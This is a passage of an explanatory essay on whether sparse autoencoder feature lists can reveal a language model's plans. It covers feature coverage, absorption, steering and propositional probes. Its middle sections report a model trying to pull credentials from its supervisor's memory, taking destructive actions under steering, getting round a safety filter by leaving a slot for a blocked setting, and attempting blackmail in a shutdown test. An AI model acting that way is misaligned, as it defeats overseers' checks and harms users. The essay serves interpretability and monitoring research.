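The ambiguity arises because a sparse autoencoder treats an activation as a sum of feature directions, and a sum has no order. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) imagine a network that represents a scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector. A duck sitting on a capybara would then have the same representation as a capybara sitting on a duck.

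Language models can answer questions about who did what to whom, so they must have some way to keep track of roles. Wattenberg and Viégas survey several possibilities. In one of them, the network transforms each vector according to its role before adding:

r = Ax + By

Here x is the entity that acts, y is the entity it acts on, and A and B are two different matrices. For example, let "virus" be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "patient" be (0, 1, 0, 0). Adding these vectors gives (1, 1, 0, 0) whichever entity does the harm. Now let A leave a vector unchanged and let B move its entries two places to the right. "The virus harms the patient" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "the patient harms the virus" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), so the network can distinguish the two statements.

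An autoencoder trained on such activations would probably find two directions for "virus", one for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. Both directions would fire on passages about viruses, so an automatic labeller could easily call both "virus". Those labels would be correct, but the inspector couldn't tell from them which role each direction represents.

Networks may also mark two words as belonging together by giving their activations similar values in one small part of the space. Only the match matters, so the values could be effectively random and change from one text to the next. There would then be no fixed direction for an autoencoder to find or for anyone to label. Wattenberg and Viégas call information that the usual tools miss in this way "dark matter". There is some evidence that language models use such matching values, but Wattenberg and Viégas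 present their account of how this kind of binding would disrupt the search for features as a conjecture, based partly on idealised cases.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a related worry in a 1988 paper, arguing that neural networks are intrinsically limited in expressing complex relations of this kind. The argument about feature lists is much more modest, because a network may handle relations perfectly well even though a list of its features omits them. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophical paper, similarly objects that the method yields a "flat dictionary" that reveals little about how the features relate.

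### Dangerous parts and dangerous wholes

The simplest argument for enumerative safety assumes that a model cannot deliberately do serious harm without using a feature that looks dangerous. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie disputed this in 2023, arguing that no feature is good or bad in itself. A feature that responds to guns may mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a dangerous gun. Segerie compared features to atoms, since the danger of each atom is a poor guide to the danger of what someone builds from them.

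The abilities that worry people also tend to belong to the whole system. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, probably draws on features for the date, its location and its users' needs. None of these would alarm an inspector, and removing them would make the model less useful. Segerie added that a system can deceive people through the way its parts interact with one another and with the world, even if none of the parts is deceptive.

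A model may behave badly without using the concept that describes the behaviour. Chalmers points out that a person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even without having the concept. The "sycophantic praise" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet might represent the concept, or it might track a tendency in the model's behaviour, and we can't tell which from the label.

A complete list of concepts could help rule out some plans, just as a chemist who finds no uranium or plutonium in a box can rule out a fission bomb. If a protein-folding model had no way to represent people, money or computers, an inspector could be fairly confident that it was not planning blackmail. The inspector would still have to check that the model could not build the missing concepts out of others. This kind of reassurance is mostly unavailable for general-purpose language models, because they learn from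 text about nearly everything people do.

### A feature with two opposite effects

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment that bears directly on Segerie's point. The card's account differs from some commentary, which has reported that the model became more aggressive when researchers suppressed its features for security risks and unsafe code.

It began with a session in which a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user objected that it had done so before. The model then searched the computer for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the live memory of the program supervising it. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active as the model started inspecting running programs. Another feature,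 for unsafe and risky code, peaked when the model suggested tools for reading the supervising program's memory.

The researchers ran the model repeatedly from this transcript while steering the "unsafe and risky code" feature. At every token they added the feature's direction to the residual stream or subtracted it, and they varied the strength. They used a language model to classify whether each run continued the search for credentials.

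Both interventions reduced the search. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. When they suppressed it, the model worked on the task by ordinary means and did not consider looking inside the running programs. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the card, gives approximate values from the chart showing that amplification cut the rate of searching from about 0.9 to nearly 0 and raised refusals to 1.0.

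In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, but stronger amplification made the model refuse. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the risky action and a negative judgement of it. Moderate amplification would introduce the idea, while stronger amplification would trigger the refusal. As further evidence, the researchers compared the feature with directions for emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and agitated, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top, but the similarity was slight (0.13, where 1 means identical).

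This is a small result, and the card shows data for only one transcript. The confidence intervals cover repeated runs from that transcript, so they don't measure how often the pattern occurs elsewhere. The card doesn't give the number of runs, and it describes the other settings without showing their data. Pushing every token in the same direction is also cruder than anything that happens in ordinary use. Still, the result fits the argument well, because "unsafe and risky code" seems to be an accurate label, yet an inspector can't tell from it whether the feature will help to start a dangerous action or help to stop it.

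The same investigation found that steering a model along directions with pleasant names can make its behaviour worse. The researchers took sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, cut each one off just before the act, and steered the model as it continued. Pushing it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" led it to deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while pushing it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. The rate of destructive actions changed by roughly 4% to 6% (*Section 4b*). The emotion directions came from stories about characters feeling each emotion rather than from the autoencoder, but in either case an inspector searching a list for sinister names would have no reason to examine "peaceful".

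In a second session, a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it did so, which is consistent with the model knowing it was doing wrong. However, a verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language, described the model as regarding the workaround as legitimate. Verbalisers can make things up, so this description isn't conclusive. Anthropic concludes that the features showed that the model was getting round a check, but not whether it thought this was wrong.

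During training, Anthropic's team flagged transcripts in which a feature of interest reached the 99th percentile of its usual activity. The team then had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, before people reviewed the most worrying of the rest. The features helped the team choose which transcripts to read, but finding out what the model was doing in them took further reading.

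### Could a feature stand for a whole thought?

The argument so far has mostly treated features as single concepts. Defenders of feature lists can reply that a feature is a direction, and a direction can also represent a whole statement, such as "the virus harms the patient" or "I want to hide this". Chalmers accepts that some features may represent statements. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet seems to represent the proposition that a piece of code is unsafe, and others might represent attitudes, such as uncertainty.

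There is good evidence that features can at least include roles. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) studied sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", which used 77 occupations and five verbs. They built autoencoders with one feature for each pairing of a word and a role, so "actor" as subject and "actor" as object were separate features. This takes 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 features, enough to describe nearly 30,000 sentences. Across six models, the reconstructions accounted for an average of 96% of the variation in the activations.

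The models also used this information. In one test, a language model had to complete a passive sentence by naming the subject of the previous sentence. The usual way to change its answer is to copy in an activation from a run with a different subject. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the difference between the two words in the subject role, applied only that difference, and got almost identical results.

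So we could use a well-labeled dictionary to work out which of two people did the seeing. The method is harder to extend to language in general, because the researchers knew in advance that every sentence had the same three-part structure and built their features to match. Without this guidance, ordinary autoencoders matched the intended pairings less well in most of the models, with scores between 73% and 98%. Zhang and McCoy also think that giving every combination of word and grammatical position its own concept would require far too many concepts.

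Role features also fail to show some of the relations between concepts when a model represents more than one proposition at once. Suppose a log lists "doctor" and "virus" as agents, "patient" and "tumour" as the things acted on, and the relations "treat" and "harm". The doctor may be treating the patient while the virus harms the tumour, or harming the patient while the virus treats the tumour. These are two of four possible pairings, all with the same role features. Recording each feature's position in the text would sometimes help, since the two propositions may be active at different words. But attention lets models gather information from many words in one place, which is why Zhang and McCoy took their activations from the full stop.

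Giving each complete proposition its own feature would remove the ambiguity, but it would require very many features. A vocabulary of 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs yields 100 billion simple noun-verb-noun propositions (10,000 × 1,000 × 10,000). Allowing for negation and three attitudes raises the total to 600 billion, whereas the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had 34 million features. Chalmers rules out a separate feature for every proposition, and expects that researchers will have to find out how models combine concepts.

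An inspector wouldn't need all 600 billion. A handful of features for attitudes such as "I intend to deceive my developers" might be enough for an alarm. This may work for kinds of misconduct that occur often, because an autoencoder learns features for patterns that recur in its data. But some combinations might be too rare to get a feature even if both of their parts had one. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture". A new plan for a new situation is likely to be at least as rare.

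### If the numbers are all there, what is missing?

Another reply assumes an ideal autoencoder, one that reconstructs every activation perfectly. Real ones leave part of the activation unexplained, but the argument about plans was supposed to hold even with perfect tools. If the reconstruction is perfect, the feature strengths contain all the information in the original activation, including whatever the model has encoded there about roles, attitudes and plans, so it is unclear what the list could leave out.

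The reply is correct about the numbers. In the notation used earlier, the decoder rebuilds the activation from the feature strengths f as W_dec f + b_dec. If g is the function computed by the rest of the network, the model's output is g(W_dec f + b_dec), exactly as it would have been without the autoencoder, so no relation has been lost. But the inspector relies on the label beside each number, and the labels may omit information that g uses. In the example with four numbers, the two "virus" directions could affect the output of g differently even if both had the same name.

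Better labels would close part of this gap. Renaming the two directions "virus as agent" and "virus as the thing acted on" would make the roles clear. In other cases, a feature's meaning depends on what later layers do, so examining the texts that activate it would not reveal its meaning. For example, a developer could copy a model that avoids harming patients and retrain only the layers after the one the autoencoder reads, so that the copy tries to harm them. The two models would differ only in g. Given the same text, they would produce the same features at the layer the autoencoder reads, so one dictionary and one log would describe them both.

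A log of every layer's activations might expose the difference between the original model and the copy, because the activations would diverge somewhere after the retrained layers began. But if the copy behaved badly only under a rare condition, the divergence might be tiny or absent until that condition arose, so someone would have to log a run that included it.

Decomposing an activation into features does not necessarily destroy information about the model's plans, but a person who has only the list of features and their labels may still be unable to recover it.

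### Only a first step?

Many interpretability researchers would find this argument uncontroversial. When Anthropic announced the Claude 3 Sonnet results, it said that we can know a model's representations without knowing how the model uses them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe their team's approach as first identifying the features and then working out how they interact.

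This is a good defence of the research. Nobody can describe how features interact before finding some features, just as nobody can explain a foreign sentence without knowing any of its words. Herd's own two suggestions also treat features as material for further investigation. One was to identify the causal relations between concepts, so that software could search a system's thinking for dangerous topics and then examine what the system was doing with them. The other was to use interpretability to check whether a model's written reasoning matched its internal processes.

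The defence doesn't justify releasing a model based on the first step. The argument about plans is therefore mainly an objection to that safety case, and it does little to undermine the value of feature research.

### Which kinds of understanding survive the argument?

At least for general-purpose models, a labelled dictionary of features would not reveal a model's plans, even if some entries described complete plans perfectly. A model that can write a convincing thriller must be able to represent a murderer's intentions, so an entry for those intentions would not show that the model shared them. The dictionary could provide reassurance only about things the model could not represent.

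If the labels in a feature log name only single concepts, the counting example applies and opposite plans can produce the same log. If they also identified roles, attitudes and which concepts belonged together, the log could reveal a plan that was active during the recorded run. It would then be closer to what Chalmers calls a thought log. Researchers have begun to recover whole propositions in simple, artificial settings. Even such a log would miss attitudes that were inactive during the run. Chalmers notes that people still believe Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. A neural network stores the counterpart of such a belief in its weights, and a plan that waits for some condition could be stored there too.

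The argument fails if the inspector has the full mechanism. The mechanism includes what the model would do on every input, so two models with opposite plans would have different mechanisms. The inspector might still overlook the difference, as programmers overlook faults in code they can read in full. Some plans would also depend on things outside the model. Segerie mentions a system that consults a recipe book and does whatever it finds there. The full mechanism would show that the system follows the book, but the inspector would have to read the recipe to learn what the system would make.

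## How complete are the feature lists that sparse autoencoders produce?

Nobody has a complete list of a large model's features yet, and some of the labels in the existing partial lists are wrong. No single figure measures how incomplete or inaccurate these lists are, because sparse autoencoders fail in several ways, and fixing one failure can make another worse.

### The part that no feature explains

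A sparse autoencoder's training loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, so leaving out a concept lowers the loss whenever including it would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the error. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, the features left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

An autoencoder can recover most of an activation and still miss concepts in it, so it doesn't follow that the dictionary held about two thirds of the model's concepts. In the miniature case with two neurons, the autoencoder rebuilt the activation (1.4, 0.8) as (1.4, 0). The activation has a squared length of 2.6 and the error has a squared length of 0.64, so by this measure the autoencoder recovered about 75% of the activation, but it missed one of the two concepts.

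Korznikov and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They generated artificial activations from known features. Their autoencoders explained 71% of the variation in these activations but recovered only 9% of the features. Artificial data may be harder or easier than data from a real model, but the result shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

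Researchers usually keep the unexplained part in their analysis without labelling it. When Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through autoencoder features in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they followed the common practice of counting the leftover error as a component if it influenced the output enough. A circuit like this can reproduce the model's behaviour well even though one of its components has no description.

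### Rare concepts go missing

Templeton and colleagues looked for gaps by testing families of concepts whose members they could list. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a name, took the five features that were strongest on the name's last token, and had a person judge whether the automatic description of any of those features specifically identified that name. The model could list every London borough when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. But even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, so about 13 were missing. The test could have overlooked a feature that ranked sixth or lower, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher.

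A larger dictionary helps, and the team found a rough rule for how much. They checked between 100 and 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a name had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the training text. The frequency at which a name had an even chance of getting a feature was slightly below this value:

1 / (number of live features)

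If a dictionary has 12 million live features, the odds are roughly even that it has one for a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens. To have the same odds for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, it would need about a billion live features.

The share of dictionary entries that never fired in the test sample also rose with dictionary size, from about 2% in the smallest to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. As a result, the 34-million-entry dictionary was eight times as large as the 4-million-entry one but had only about four times as many features that fired. The team expected better training methods to reduce the share that never fired.

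Some of the concepts that a safety inspector most wants to find, such as a new way to sabotage an evaluation, may be very rare in ordinary text. One possible remedy is to train the autoencoder on more text about these concepts. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether this would work, because their autoencoders had learned from text much like Claude's own training data. A concept that was rare in one set was rare in the other, so the gaps in the feature list could have come from either. The remedy also requires the inspector to know in advance which concepts to look for, and enumerative safety was supposed to make that unnecessary.

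### Splitting and absorption

The smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. It happens because a larger dictionary has room to give common variants of a concept their own directions, which reconstruct the activations with fewer active features than one general direction plus corrections.

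Splitting makes it hard to say what a complete list would be. An inspector who has eleven features for San Francisco knows more than one who has a single feature, but a still larger dictionary might have fifty. Larger dictionaries also contain new features as well as finer versions of old ones. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart near the San Francisco feature in the smallest. The number of features therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose, and there may be no number at which the list is complete.

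Absorption is more troublesome because it makes an apparently sound feature fail. Suppose that all mathematical text adds (1, 0) to an activation and algebra adds a further (0, 1), so text about geometry gives (1, 0) and text about algebra gives (1, 1). One possible dictionary has separate directions for mathematics, (1, 0), and algebra, (0, 1). Another has the same mathematics direction but includes mathematics in the algebra feature, whose direction becomes (0.71, 0.71). Both dictionaries rebuild both activations perfectly, so the loss is only the sparsity penalty, again with λ at 0.1.

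| Text | Activation | Separate: strengths (mathematics, algebra) | Loss | Absorbed: strengths (mathematics, algebra) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| geometry | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.10 | (1, 0) | 0.10 |
| algebra | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.20 | (0, 1.41) | 0.14 |

Training favours the second dictionary because it has the lower loss. Its mathematics feature fires on geometry but not on algebra. Someone who read only the passages where the feature fires would see that they are all about mathematics and would have no reason to suspect that the feature misses algebra.

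The same could happen to a feature for deception. If one kind of deception, such as lying on a loan application, is common enough to get its own feature, the general feature might stop firing on it. The log would still contain the specific feature, but an alarm attached to the general one would not go off.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) mentions a partial remedy, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its training requires a small first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on. If the mathematics feature is alone in the smallest part, the squared error on algebra is 2 when the feature doesn't fire and 1 when it fires at strength 1. This reduction is far larger than the extra penalty of 0.1, so the feature learns to fire on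 algebra. Matryoshka autoencoders usually reconstruct activations less exactly than standard ones with a dictionary of the same size.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and a different start can lead to a different dictionary for the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B and changed only the random start. About 30% of the features were shared between runs. Costa and Tolooshams cite this result alongside theoretical work that offers two explanations: more than one dictionary can fit the same activations, and training can settle on a solution that is only partly right.

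If every feature in both runs is real, the overlap gives a crude estimate of how many remain to be found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. If 30% of the second catch is marked, the first catch was about 30% of the fish in the lake. By the same reasoning, 131,000 features would be about 30% of a total of roughly 440,000. The true total would probably be larger, because common features are easier to find and so turn up in both runs more often than chance would predict.

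Merging the dictionaries from many runs could fill gaps in the list, but it could also add false entries, because some features that appear in only one run may be artefacts of that run rather than concepts the model uses. Whether or not those features are real, an inspector who receives one dictionary should ask what a second run would have found.

### Features that stay silent on clear cases

Absorption is one reason a feature may fail to fire when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens, from any cause, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They took 15 passages on which a feature fired and had a language model write ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity was the share of the new passages on which it fired. The language model saw only the original passages, not a label for the feature, so a badly worded label could not distort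 the score.

Most features in a million-feature dictionary for Google's small Gemma 2 2B model did well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new passages were fair, the researchers showed people passages that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with genuine examples. The judges rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the feature's usual examples, close to the 83% for passages that had activated it.

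Ten passages give only a rough score for any one feature. Tian and colleagues also excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and features that no longer fired when their examples were shortened. In dictionaries of this size, these rules removed 79% of the features. The 6% therefore describes relatively common and simple features, and rare ones could be better or worse.

Wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity across seven types of autoencoder, meaning that their features fired less reliably when their concepts were present. The obvious way to find features for the missing boroughs is to make the dictionary wider. An inspector who did so would have more of the concepts but could rely less on each feature.

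### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

A label based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly may not fit the passages that activate it weakly. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 passages matched the label for each of four features. The passages with the strongest activations all matched well, but weaker ones matched less closely. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure activated weakly on mechanics' instructions about which hole to put a part through. The team was not very worried, because the strongest activations affect behaviour most, and rounding very weak ones down to zero removes many of the poor matches with little harm.

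A label can also fit every example and still mislead people about what the feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and related contexts. Both became active at the same token when a model read the question "What is the color of grass?" The examples that activated them most strongly looked alike, and both features made similar words more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

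To find out why, the researchers looked at the later features that each one usually feeds. The feature that had mattered was connected to naming colours. The other was connected to hexadecimal colour codes, and when the researchers suppressed it, the model's answer to a question about the hex value of green changed from the code for green to the code for blue. These features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute. Researchers label both kinds of feature in the same way.

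The team then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates by how likely each was to be that feature. A score of 0 would mean Opus always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Given only each feature's strongest examples, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. It scored 0.355 when also given the words each feature promoted and its connections to later features. The test was small and used features chosen to be easily confused, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

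In a related experiment, researchers tested several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 that seemed to represent desperation. They used a fictional scenario in which an assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. It attempted blackmail when the researchers strengthened one of the features, but not when they strengthened the others. That feature fed later features about acting in desperation, while the others fed features about discussing it. An inspector checking the model's safety with only the usual labels would have had little basis for choosing which feature to watch.

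### Comparisons with simpler methods

A flawed dictionary could still be the best tool for a practical job, so researchers have compared autoencoders with alternatives that need less computation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an influential comparison, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, in March 2025. It tested how well the methods detected harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples.

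A probe that read the whole activation was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe that combined about 20 features handled familiar requests well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. A probe trained on the activations the autoencoder rebuilt also did worse on unfamiliar requests than the probe on the originals, so the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent that the model had represented. Training autoencoders on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team cut back its basic research on autoencoders, an early step in the change of direction that Smith and seven colleagues later described.

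Arora and colleagues, reviewing other comparisons, also note that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse dictionaries. A probe has an advantage because it is built for the one question its examples define. But it doesn't produce a list of features, so its success doesn't help someone find out what else the model represents.

Random baselines test whether an autoencoder's features reflect what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The features received automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks. Korznikov and colleagues used a trained model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for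 fully trained ones, and nearly matched them at picking out known concepts and editing the model's behaviour.

Given these results, being able to describe a feature is weaker evidence that the model uses the corresponding concept. The results do not prove that trained dictionaries are worthless, because the tests may be too easy. Text has a lot of structure of its own, and even a random network preserves some of it.

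Steering results have a similar problem. If a feature is one of the model's own working parts, changing it should alter the relevant behaviour and little else. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compares two ways of changing whether a model refuses a request: switching off autoencoder features, and steering along an ordinary direction, calculated as the average activation for one kind of response minus the average for another. The paper also measures general knowledge and arithmetic to see what else changed.

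Autoencoder features at first looked more efficient than the ordinary direction, changing behaviour more for the same total disturbance. But the comparison was uneven, because the features acted at one layer and the ordinary direction was spread across all of them. When the researchers confined both to the same layer in Gemma 2 9B, the advantage reversed at every level of disturbance they compared. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, the features kept a large advantage, but only against the ordinary direction spread across all layers. No single feature worked as a switch in these tests. Whether feature steering is well localised therefore seems to depend on the model and, even more, on the comparison used.

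### What a small gap would mean

Future dictionaries will probably be much better than these. But if a hypothetical model used 10 million concepts, a dictionary that covered 99% of them, with every label correct, would still miss 100,000.

1% × 10,000,000 = 100,000 concepts that nobody has examined

Suppose also that 20 of the 10 million are important for safety. If the gaps fell at random, the chance that the dictionary included all 20 would be 0.99^20, or about 82%, leaving the inspector about an 18% chance of missing at least one. The chance of missing one would be higher if dangerous concepts are rarer than average, since rare concepts are more likely to be absent from the dictionary.

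It's also unclear how the inspector would learn that the coverage was 99%. Templeton and colleagues could count the missing boroughs because there is a complete list of London's boroughs, but there is no such list of everything a model represents. Researchers can estimate coverage for the families of concepts they think to check, but they would have to assume that coverage is similar for the rest.

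How much missing features matter depends on what the developer wants to claim. Enumerative safety depends on the claim that no dangerous feature exists, and one missing feature can make that claim false. Grosse's alarm uses only a few features, so it can work with 100,000 concepts unexamined, as long as the right few features are on the list and activate when they should.

An alarm may work even if its feature has poor sensitivity, provided the misses are independent, because harmful projects take many steps. A feature that fires on half of the relevant occasions would then miss ten in a row with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. But the misses may well be correlated. Under absorption, a feature misses every instance of a whole subtype of the behavior, so a model engaged in that subtype could take a thousand steps without setting off the alarm.

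An incomplete feature list matters much less when researchers are looking for ideas to test. Anthropic noticed a feature that responded to errors in code without first listing every kind of bug, and the missing borough features did not affect that discovery. Researchers also use autoencoders to search collections of text for unexpected patterns, compare two versions of a model, and help find aims that someone has hidden in a model. They can then test each idea with other methods. A probe cannot replace an autoencoder here, because someone must decide what the probe should detect before training it.

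### Would neurons make a better list?

Some of these failures come from the autoencoder rather than the model, so a list of the model's own parts, such as its neurons, might avoid them. For years the obstacle to such a list was that individual neurons seemed to make no sense, but work from 2026 has considerably weakened that belief.

In January, Arora and colleagues showed that neurons can describe a computation as economically as autoencoder features. Their main task was grammatical agreement. A model has to continue "The athlete that the managers…" with "like" rather than "likes", for example. The researchers chose a set of neurons as the circuit, replaced everything outside it with average values, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb. If m stands for that preference, then:

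faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing)

The first test keeps the circuit and replaces everything else in the model, and a perfect circuit scores 1. The second test replaces the circuit and keeps everything else, so the ideal score is 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to the ideal score on both tests.

Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because researchers studied the MLP's output, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. The agreement task is simple and uses templates, but the team also traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital.

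Cammarata went further in October, estimating that 90% of neuron poles have one main job. About 7% more have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the other 2–4%. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure used. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

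Reactions were divided. According to Newsroom America's report on the essay (2026), Potts called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Both percentages could be roughly right, because saying what each neuron mainly responds to is a much smaller achievement than explaining how they all work together.

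More detailed evidence appeared in November. Tigges and colleagues found that a judge model could use a neuron's description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. However, the passages on which the neuron did not fire were random text, and telling a passage about Colorado from a random one is easier than telling it from a passage about Utah. In the work that found neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

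Unlike a sparse autoencoder's feature list, a list of a model's neurons is complete from the start, because engineers fixed their number when they designed the model. It has no dead entries from dictionary training and leaves no reconstruction error in the MLPs, and a second inspector would get the same list. People still have to describe each neuron correctly, but they can count how many they have not explained.

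That count could still be large. A hypothetical model with a million neurons would have two million poles, and 2–4% of those is 40,000 to 80,000. The descriptions also need the same testing as labels for autoencoder features, because both come from samples of text and may fail on rare inputs.

Weak activations are another difficulty. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the parts of a Qwen model that handle particular kinds of token, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But that average could hide large changes on a few unusual passages, which might be the ones a safety inspector cares about. inneratom-ai adds that the 92.2% figure left out a component that is active on every token. When that component is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%.

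The log would also become much harder to read. Under the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error, inneratom-ai found that the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest needed 286,000. A thousand-token answer from the largest model would therefore produce about 286 million entries. The Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders used fewer than 300 features per token at one layer, but the comparison is uneven because the neurons span every layer and preserve the model's predictions much better.

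In practice, neurons have some of the same limits as autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text without training anything. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

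A complete list of neurons would also cover only the MLPs, because the attention layers have no neurons of this kind. A concept that the model spreads across fifty neurons would have no entry of its own. An inspector who knew the main function of every neuron would still have to work out which combinations form the thought that "the virus harms the patient", and whether the model believes or intends it.

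## Can researchers read whole thoughts, and tell beliefs from goals?

Researchers can read some whole propositions from a language model's activations, but so far mainly in restricted settings where they knew in advance which propositions could occur. They have made less progress in telling whether a proposition represents a belief or a goal, and goals are harder to detect than beliefs.

### Reading a small world

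Early work used probes for particular propositions. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) gave models text about miniature worlds, such as a row of beakers of coloured liquid, and trained probes to predict each beaker's final contents from the activations.

A better-known study from 2023 used Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves without showing it a board, then found that they could use probes to work out from its activations which squares held which discs. When they changed the activations so that a black disc read as white, the network's moves fit the altered board. Chalmers considers this stronger evidence than the probe results alone, because a probe can pick up a correlation that the network never uses.

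An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, which makes 192 propositions. Nobody could train a separate probe for each of the 600 billion simple propositions in the earlier count.

### How a model keeps Greg with Italy

The alternative is to probe for concepts and then find out how the model has linked them. A model that reads "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru." has to link Greg to Italy and Laura to Peru. This is the binding problem, which researchers have long studied in human minds and neural networks.

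In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt found that a model's activation at a name or a country is roughly a sum of two parts:

activation = vector for the word + binding vector

In a simplified example, the binding vector is (1, 0) for both Greg and Italy, and (0, 1) for both Laura and Peru. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 1 for Greg and Italy but 0 for Greg and Peru. When the researchers swapped two people's binding vectors in a real model, its answers about them swapped too.

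Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a method for reading propositions on this finding. It works in four steps:

1. A name probe examines the activation at every token. It has a direction for each name, based on the average activation for that name, and it reports the closest match, or nothing if no match is strong enough.
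2. A country probe does the same for countries, and two more probes cover occupations and foods.
3. For each country it has found, the method looks for the name whose binding vector matches best. It compares the activations only within the binding subspace, a small set of directions that carries the binding vectors.
4. It outputs the pair as a proposition, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

The hard part was finding the binding subspace. The researchers took a text about two people and moved the binding vectors to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then looked for changes that would restore the right answer. Let F(x, y) be the probability of a right answer after adding x to a name's activation and y to a country's. The matrix of second derivatives

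H = ∂²F / ∂x ∂y

shows which changes to the name and the country help when made together. Fifty directions out of 5,120 were enough to capture the binding. Swapping only this part of the activations between two names swapped the model's answers, even in texts about three people.

### How well the probes worked

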